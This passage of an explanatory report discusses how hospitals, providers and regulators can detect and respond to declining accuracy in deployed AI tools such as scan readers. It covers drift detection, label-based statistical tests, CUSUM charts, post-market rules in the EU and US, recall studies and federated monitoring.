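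The amount of data these tests need depends on the change. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested free monitoring software on aerial photographs in groups of 16, 32 and 64. A classifier's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 84% on photographs from another collection. One test detected the change of collection in nearly every group of 16, while others needed larger groups. Subtler changes need far more images. When Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, raised the share of men among chest X-ray patients, their detector never reached significance with 500 images. With 4,000, it did once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect that many images.

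### Why a shift alarm is not a performance alarm

A jump in the flag rate may mean only that the disease has become more common, and label-free accuracy estimators can't distinguish that from a drop in accuracy. A better way to judge a drift detector is to run it where the true error is known.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring in simulations of a mobile-phone network. The monitored model estimates how radio signals change on the way from a phone to a base station. One detector looked for drift in the model's inputs, and another looked for drift in its activations, the values inside the network. A third estimated the model's error. Phones regularly send known signals, so the monitor could hide some of these from the model and check the model's estimates against them.

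The researchers set each monitor to have a 5% false alarm rate in a familiar radio environment. In an unfamiliar environment, the activation detector flagged 59% of time windows, though the model's error had barely changed. In another, the error had risen severely, but the input detector flagged only 13% of windows. The table gives the results for all conditions. Its last column gives the positive predictive value, assuming that the error has risen harmfully in 10% of windows.

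| What the monitor tracks | Harmful windows flagged | Harmless windows flagged | Share of alarms that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on known signals | 82% | 9% | 50% |
| Activations | 58% | 34% | 16% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% | 12% |

More data made this problem worse. When the researchers averaged over five windows, the error monitor flagged 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones, but the two drift detectors' alarm rates in harmless windows rose to 60% and 53%. With more data, a drift detector gets better at detecting all changes, including harmless ones. A hospital has no equivalent of the known signals, so it would need labels to copy the error monitor.

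Medical images can also change without a clear drop in model performance. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that used both images and model outputs picked up the change after some delay, while the model's average AUC across 14 findings stayed stable. The average may have masked some declines, since scores for single findings moved more than the averages did in their other experiments. AUC also doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold still works.

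Badea and colleagues found a mathematical reason for some of the harmless alarms. Their chest X-ray models turn each image into 1,024 numbers, h, and a final layer calculates the outputs as z = Wh + b. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to h has no effect on z. For the five findings the researchers studied, 1,019 of 1,024 independent directions have this property. The researchers made six such changes that left all the models' outputs the same. An MMD test on h raised an alarm for all six changes, while an MMD test on the outputs raised no alarms.

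The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. But in a second pair of models, the researchers shifted the outputs directly, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output monitor caught the four largest of the six shifts, while the internal monitor caught none.

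No signal predicted every kind of harm. The average change in predicted probabilities best predicted harm to the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predictions and outcomes, with less than half the error of a simple guess based on the average harm. For losses of AUC, its error was 63% larger than that of the same kind of guess. The algebra carries over to a commercial product, but the ranking of signals may not, because the alterations were artificial and the first pair of models was mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71.

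A shift alarm is still a useful reason to investigate. Badea and colleagues think an alarm from the internal numbers can justify checking how the images were taken and processed, but that human review or a return to an earlier version requires evidence of harm. Kore and colleagues would use drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels.

### How long a few labels take

With true answers, the hospital can test sensitivity itself, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from s₀ to s₁ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, it needs roughly this many true cases:

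n = (1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)))² / (s₀ − s₁)²

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes 69 true cases. At two true cases a week, that is 35 weeks, during which the tool would miss about 14 people instead of seven. Detecting a fall to 50% would take only about eight cases, or four weeks. A hospital with ten true cases a year would need seven years to detect the fall to 80%.

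Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A company that tests 20 sites every week at the 5% level will get an average of one false alarm a week, even if nothing has changed. To get only one a year, it would have to test at about the 0.1% level. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% would then take about 160 true cases at each site, or 80 weeks.

### Control charts

A control chart called CUSUM (cumulative sum) makes better use of the same cases by adding up evidence over time. For the invented tool, each missed case adds 6 points and each detected case subtracts 1, but the total never goes below zero:

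C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t), where x_t is +6 for a miss and −1 for a detection

The points reflect how strongly each result suggests that sensitivity is 80% rather than 90%. A miss is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, while a detection is only slightly less likely, and the logarithms of these two likelihood ratios are in the proportion of about 6 to −1. The floor at zero prevents years of good results from hiding a recent decline.

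If the hospital sets the alarm at 30 points, a tool that still has 90% sensitivity will cause a false alarm about once every 920 true cases, or once in nearly nine years. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the alarm comes after an average of 61 true cases, or about 30 weeks. Twenty hospitals with such charts would together have a false alarm every 23 weeks.

Those figures depend on a correct baseline. A local test with 139 cases measures sensitivity only to within about five points. If the tool's sensitivity had been 87% from the start, the same chart would raise an alarm every 250 cases or so, though nothing had changed. Darabi and colleagues had a related difficulty. Their CUSUM chart of their model's error met its target for false alarms in 113 of 135 settings. Most of the failures came in good radio conditions, where the error was usually small but occasionally spiked. A threshold that allowed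 for such spikes met the target in all 135 settings once the researchers had 200 windows of normal data for setting it, but alarms tended to come later.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data. If staff recalculate it after every case and stop when it looks bad, they give chance many opportunities to cross the line. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a bound that should fail 10% of the time, and its failure rate soon exceeded 10%. Their own test works as follows:

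1. Choose a tolerance ε, the rise in error that the user will accept.
2. From old labelled data, calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate.
3. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times together.
4. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε.

If the average error has never risen by more than ε, the probability that the test ever gives a false alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. With δ at 5%, 20 sites would produce at most one false alarm in total, on average, over the life of the system. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, and harmless shifts don't count as degradation. To track sensitivity, the hospital can enter only true cases and count misses as errors.

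The test can be slow to detect a recent change because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose a tool misses 10% of its first 200 true cases and then begins to miss 30%. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't cross the 15% limit until 67 cases later, even without any statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test at every step to catch recent changes, but this makes the guarantee much weaker. With δ at 5%, the guarantee is only that the first false alarm will come after at least 20 steps on average. Large failures are easier to catch with this family of methods. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

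### Stretching a few labels with predictions

A hospital may be able to label only a few scans each week but have hundreds of others. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, then use the few true labels to correct its mistakes. The estimate of the error rate is

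η × (error on unlabelled cases, by guessed labels) + (error on labelled cases, by true labels) − η × (error on labelled cases, by guessed labels)

Suppose the guessed labels imply that the tool is wrong on 8% of 1,000 unlabelled scans. On 100 labelled scans, it is wrong on 11% by the true labels and 9% by the guessed ones. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 8 + 11 − 9 = 10%. The bias in the guesses cancels out on average, however bad they are, if the labelled scans are a random sample of the same patients.

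Good guesses make the estimate less noisy, and η controls how much weight the guesses get. The method sets η from earlier data so that a poor second model has little influence. It then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to the new estimate and keeps the same kind of guarantee against false alarms.

The measured savings in true labels are modest. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled photographs per step. After the average error passed the limit, the new method needed about 160 true labels to raise an alarm, compared with 200 for true labels alone. When a language model started to receive harder questions, the new method needed about 220 instead of 250. These are savings of 20% and 12%, or 5% to 6% counting every label since monitoring began. A method that used no new labels didn't raise an alarm during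 the photograph experiment.

Cutting the hypothetical hospital's 35-week wait by a fifth would still leave 28 weeks. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the wait for every method.

### Labels that come late or depend on the tool

All these calculations leave out the wait for labels. In the music-streaming example, Leest and colleagues had to wait 37 days to learn which subscribers had left. A hospital that waits two years for follow-up has to add those two years to the 35 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid when labels arrive late in batches, but the wait still delays detection.

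Late labels also distort early results. People the tool flags have a biopsy within weeks, while those it misses may not learn they are ill until symptoms appear. Sensitivity therefore looks high at first and falls as the missed cases come in. The hospital can compare groups of patients fairly by using the results known at the same interval after their scans, for example six months after scanning for both this March's patients and last March's.

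Software that extracts labels from doctors' notes can also lose accuracy over time. Kore and colleagues cite research that found more negative language in notes about obese patients. If a hospital began to treat more of these patients, the labels could become less accurate even if the software didn't change.

Labels are hardest to use when the tool has influenced them, as its alerts may have in the Dublin embolism study. Suppose doctors investigate everyone the tool flags and find half of the cases it misses. If the tool's true sensitivity were 90%, the records for 100 sick people would contain 90 flagged cases and five others, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. If true sensitivity fell to 80%, they would contain 80 flagged cases and 10 others, an apparent sensitivity of 89%. The ten-point fall would look like six points, and detecting it would take about 117 recorded cases instead of 69.

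If doctors also came to trust the tool and found only a quarter of the cases it missed, the records would show 80 cases found by the tool and five found by doctors, a recorded sensitivity of 94%. That figure would have hardly changed, even though the number of sick people with no diagnosis had risen from five in 100 to 15. The remedy, as in the test before launch, is to give a random sample of unflagged people the reference test. Radiologists can also read some scans before they see the tool's answer.

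The bias can be in the opposite direction for a warning that prompts treatment. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the useful alert may look like a false alarm in the records.

### Finding the cause

The quickest check after an alarm is to rerun a fixed set of stored scans. If identical files now get different scores, the cause is a change in the software rather than in the patients. If the scores are the same, staff can split the recent results by scanner, software version, clinic and date. A jump in scores on one machine on the day of an upgrade, like the one de Vries and colleagues found in mammography, suggests acquisition shift. A gradual change on every machine is more likely to come from changes in the patients or in how doctors refer them.

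Several things may have changed at once, and the most visible fault may not be the harmful one. Leest and colleagues' counterfactual model testing estimates how much each repair would help. It starts with old labelled data, weights them to resemble current customers and reproduces every known data fault in them. It then runs the model twice, once with all the faults and once with a single fault removed:

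gain from repair j = (performance with every fault except j) − (performance with every fault)

The researchers tried this on 12 weeks of the streaming data, with five simulated faults. In week 6, the system failed to find many customers' profiles. This would have looked alarming on a dashboard, but fixing it would have gained little, and correcting the codes for payment types would have helped most. By week 9, correcting a change in currency units gave the largest gain. Without the weighting for current customers, the method would have estimated that this repair was slightly harmful.

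In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the customers who left. The method also failed to predict a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults caused that drop, and the researchers don't know what did.

The method works only for faults that someone has noticed and can reproduce, so it depends on good records. For each prediction, Leest and colleagues would store whether the system found the customer's profile, how old the data were and which software version processed them. For a hospital, the equivalent records would be the scanner model, its software version, the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel.

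### Choosing a response

The right response depends mostly on the cause, though a hospital may have to act before it knows the cause.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Stored scans now get different scores | Go back to the previous software version |
| Images from one scanner have changed | Read that scanner's images without the tool until someone has repaired or tested it |
| Scores have shifted but still rank patients well | Set a new threshold and test it on later cases |
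| Patients or the disease have changed, probably for good | Retrain, with the tool switched off or under closer supervision in the meantime |
| The tool ranks patients poorly and no repair is in sight | Withdraw it |

Falling back on an older method is often the best first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. In Darabi and colleagues' simulations, switching to a conventional method whenever it had the lower estimated error cut the average error by 42% to 61% compared with always using the AI model. Retraining added very little. Letting the model train itself on live data made its errors 1.2 to 5.4 times as large after 200 steps. The results also support checking such updates on fresh data, since a check of this kind rejected 91 of 147.

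The same study shows that a fallback can make results worse if it relies on the wrong metric. The system chose the method that estimated the radio signal with less error, but users care about whether their data arrive. When conditions switched repeatedly, the system lost 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% for the conventional method alone. Similarly, a hospital whose alarm is based on overall accuracy could keep using a tool that raises few false alarms but misses many cancers.

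Retraining takes time and may need new approval, so it makes sense only if the change will last longer than that process. A model that is ready after 20 weeks is too late for a 12-week outbreak. Retraining is also the wrong response to a data fault. If a broken connection records active customers as inactive, a retrained model learns to give inactivity little weight, and its predictions will be wrong again when someone repairs the connection.

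It can be reasonable for a hospital to withdraw a tool even when monitoring has raised no alarm. At a hospital with ten true cases a year, no test of the tool's sensitivity could detect a fall to 80% within a useful time. The hospital could pool its results with similar hospitals, or have radiologists read every scan as carefully as they did before the tool was introduced. If it can do neither, it has no good way to tell whether the tool is missing more patients, and the safer choice is to stop using it.

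## Post-market monitoring duties and what they have found

A hospital with ten true cases a year can't tell from its own data whether a tool is getting worse, but the provider may have sold the same tool to hundreds of hospitals. Post-market monitoring could combine their data. The table shows who has to monitor a medical AI product after sale and what they have to report.

| Rules | Provider | Hospital |
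|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law, in force | Monitors the product throughout its life; reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and significant rises in minor ones | Each country decides what hospitals must report |
| EU AI Act, in practice from August 2028 for medical devices | Collects and analyzes data on performance | Monitors the system, keeps its logs, tells the provider about problems and stops using it if it poses a risk |
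| US device rules, in force | Reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, usually within 30 days | Reports deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days, but need not report malfunctions |

### Duties in the EU

EU medical device law comes closest to covering a gradual decline in performance. A deterioration in a device's performance counts as an incident even if no patient is harmed, and the provider must report a statistically significant rise in such incidents. But the provider can calculate a trend only from the misses reported to it, and hospitals don't pass on most of that information.

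Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't mention separate results for each hospital or scanner, but an authority could reasonably require them, because a provider can hardly check that a product still suits a particular setting without data from that setting.

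Article 26 will require hospitals and other deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, which gives the provider a say in what they watch. Instructions that recommend only "regular review" would not lead anyone to compare scanners. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. In the invented scan reader example, some diagnoses take two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the scores needed to identify the cases the tool had missed.

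Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must report one within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if it may have caused a death. For medical devices, the article applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because harm to patients, such as a missed cancer, is already reported under device law.

The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit their plans to their own organizations. A mammography product and a hiring tool need different plans, but without a common form, an authority may struggle to combine two providers' results for the same make of scanner.

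The amendment lets the Commission exempt some products from parts of the AI Act, but not from Articles 26, 72 or 73. For machinery, the Commission must add the provider's duties in Articles 72 and 73 to the separate machinery regulation. This requirement does not cover Article 26, so a warehouse that moves a robot to a new kind of floor may have no equivalent duty to monitor it and inform the manufacturer.

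Some reports may also not reach the country concerned. Providers of certain systems built on their own general-purpose models will report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which will inform the authority in the provider's home country. The new paragraph does not mention the country where the incident happened.

### Why incident reports miss a gradual decline

A tool that slowly loses accuracy makes more of the same mistakes it always made. If the invented tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital with 100 true cases a year, it misses 20 people instead of 10. Nobody can pick out the extra 10, because each looks like an ordinary miss. A radiologist has usually read the scan too, so when the disease is discovered later, staff are likely to treat the miss as human error. If the radiologist found the disease without the tool's help, the patient came to no harm and the hospital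 may see nothing to report.

By November 2024, the FDA's public database held 489 reports about AI devices the agency had cleared by July 2023. The reports concerned 36 of the 691 devices, and 458 of the reports described malfunctions. For comparison, the embolism tool in Dublin missed 11 known clots in four months. At that rate, fifteen hospitals would together miss about 490 clots in a year.

People who report a problem also seldom name the scanner or the software version. They name the product that seems to be at fault, and they may not know which release was running or think the scanner relevant. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the reports on 903 devices. They found the reports by searching for manufacturer and product names, then sorted the problems into 27 broad categories, one of which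 covers all software, including AI.

The missing details matter a great deal when performance drops on only one scanner model. Suppose 200 hospitals use the invented tool, each with 100 true cases a year, and one miss in 20 leads to a report. At 90% sensitivity, the provider would receive about 100 reports a year. If sensitivity then fell to 80% at the eight hospitals with scanner C, the total would rise to about 104, which nobody would notice. If every report named the scanner, the provider would see reports for scanner C double from about four to eight. Without a drop in sensitivity, chance would produce eight or more in only about 5% of years.

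*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* proposes either that reports cover more than traditional adverse events or that regulators rely less on reports. It warns that AI devices keep changing after sale, which could make it harder for users to spot problems unless reporting improves.

So far, local failures have tended to come to light when researchers looked for them, as with the low scores on Philips images in Switzerland and the tripled recall rates after a mammography upgrade. Poorer countries may have nobody checking for them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that FDA clearance often makes it possible to sell a tool worldwide, including in countries that have not tested it on their own patients. US rules cover foreign incidents involving devices also sold in the United States, but only if the manufacturer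 hears about them.

### What the FDA has done since 2025

In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and others how they monitor AI devices in practice, including what they measure, which data they use, what prompts further investigation and what obstacles they face. *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and infrastructure as possible causes of declining performance. It also acknowledges that the retrospective tests used to evaluate many devices are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The document set no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

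On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) sought further comment with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which included post-market monitoring among its topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

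The most practical step is a contract with ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical devices. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Full results are therefore unlikely before 2028. A hospital with an unusual scanner will benefit only if the dashboards separate results by equipment and software version and enough of the recruited hospitals own that scanner.

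ECRI has also opened its existing problem-reporting network to reports about AI and has begun to receive them, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The network gives staff another place to report a fault, but it depends on someone noticing one.

### What recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled at least once by November 2024. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that many faults were present at launch and did not develop through drift. However, many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for late recalls.

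Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence. Of the 903 devices they studied, 43 had a recall, and the risk at any given time was 1.39 times as high for devices with no information on clinical studies as for those with published studies. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so their data are also compatible with no difference. Better testing before sale plausibly prevents some recalls, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

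Recall counts depend partly on how many people can notice a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that their products are in more hospitals, so more users can find the faults.

A low recall count does not prove that a tool works everywhere. A company can fix a problem through an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the company labelled it a recall. A tool that works as designed on most machines but performs badly on one may also never be recalled.

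### Hospital tests and registries

Many US hospitals test AI on their own patients' data. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. A hospital that tested a model only once, before launch, could presumably answer yes, so the share that kept checking afterwards may be lower.

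Some large organizations monitor their AI much more extensively. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic in the United States runs daily, weekly and annual checks on its radiology AI, covering usage, failures, data drift and staff feedback. The paper also describes many hospitals as short of the staff, equipment and money for such work.

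A registry can help smaller hospitals by collecting results from all its members. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which checks AI results against radiologists' reports and lets each member compare its figures with the others'. If enough members own the same scanner, the registry could reveal a problem with it. But, as in the Dublin study, a registry that takes its labels from radiologists' reports can't detect what both the tool and the radiologist missed.

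The PRECISE-AI programme at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, supports tools that automatically detect when a clinical AI system has lost accuracy, find the cause and correct it. Automatic correction would probably need a change plan agreed with the FDA in advance. It would also need reliable labels, because a system that learned from faulty ones could become less accurate.

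### Sharing statistics without sharing patients

Privacy rules make it hard to pool scans from many hospitals, but hospitals can share totals. Each hospital could count its scans, flags, confirmed cases and misses for each make of scanner and each software version, and send only those numbers to a central office. Ten hospitals with the same scanner and two true cases a week each could detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in three and a half weeks, instead of the 35 weeks one hospital would need alone, though they would still have to wait for the diagnoses.

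FAMOS follows this federated approach but does not use diagnoses. The software analyzes X-rays and AI outputs inside each hospital's network. Only summary results leave the hospital, and they reach a shared dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. Luis and colleagues simulated live use by running two commercial products on 1,462 stored chest X-rays at two large NHS organizations in Britain.

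One part of FAMOS looks for unusual images. At the first site, it flagged 78 of 898 (8.7%), and most of these had real problems, such as poor positioning. But the researchers had used the same images to set the threshold, at a level that would flag slightly under 10% of them, so the 8.7% doesn't show that the images had changed.

Another part of FAMOS monitors the AI's answers. For each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, it calculates how often the product should report it, given the patients' age and sex. CUSUM charts are then used to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. They raised alarms for three of one product's findings and one of the other's. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts and an average of four false alarms, so all four alarms could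 be due to chance.

FAMOS also tracks how often people accept the AI's answers. At each site, four readers judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the researchers' model. The readers there were more junior and fitted the sessions around their clinical work, so they may have begun to trust the products too much, or they may have learned when the products were right. The study had no correct answers to compare against, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. No single reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

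The simulation shows that the software can run in two hospitals and produce summaries quickly. It couldn't measure how often FAMOS would catch a real decline, because the researchers planted no known fault and neither provider updated its product during the study. No doctor had to decide how to respond to an alarm while patients were waiting. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform, so an independent test on live cases would be especially useful.

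The study also lost some of its evidence because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team extracted the second site's data too late. As a result, the team could compare the two sites only on the readers' behaviour, although comparing sites is one of the main reasons to link them.

### Who should pay and who should act

Comments on the FDA's discussion paper show that this is still in dispute. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, called for manufacturers to be held accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include manufacturers and health systems, warned in its letter that badly calibrated rules could discourage investment and delay useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also asked the agency to consider what is feasible for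 the hospitals that use these tools.

There are good reasons to make the provider responsible for monitoring. It can compare hundreds of hospitals and notice that a problem affects only one make of scanner, and it is usually the only party that can repair the model. It can also spread the cost. If monitoring each hospital cost $50,000 a year, that would be $1 per scan at a hospital with 50,000 scans a year and $25 at one with 2,000. The provider could include monitoring in a standard price per scan, so that both hospitals paid the same rate.

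Providers can reply that they don't have the diagnoses. Tesla can collect driving data from its cars for its monthly reports to the Dutch authority, but a company that sells a scan reader usually doesn't learn which patients turned out to be ill. A hospital may also replace a scanner or change which patients it refers without telling the provider. Hospital staff hear about such changes first and can stop using the tool the same day. Another drawback of leaving all the monitoring to the provider is that it may be reluctant to search hard for a fault that could lead to a recall.

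Most of these arguments concern different tasks, so dividing the work could satisfy both sides. The provider would pay for the pooled analysis and for repairs, and the hospital would record changes to its equipment and decide when to stop using the tool. A registry or another outside body could compare the sites.

It is harder to decide who should pay for diagnosing a random sample of unflagged patients, because the diagnoses are expensive and only the hospital can arrange them. One fair rule would be that the provider pays to check its advertised accuracy on equipment it sells the system for, and the hospital pays for checks after a change of its own, such as a new threshold.

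Whoever pays, the hospital needs to decide who can act on a bad result. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool, Health Data Management reported. Someone needs the authority to override the tool in a single case, someone to suspend it across a department, and someone to judge when it is safe to use again. Otherwise, a provider's warning about scanner C could reach a hospital where nobody is authorized to switch the tool off.
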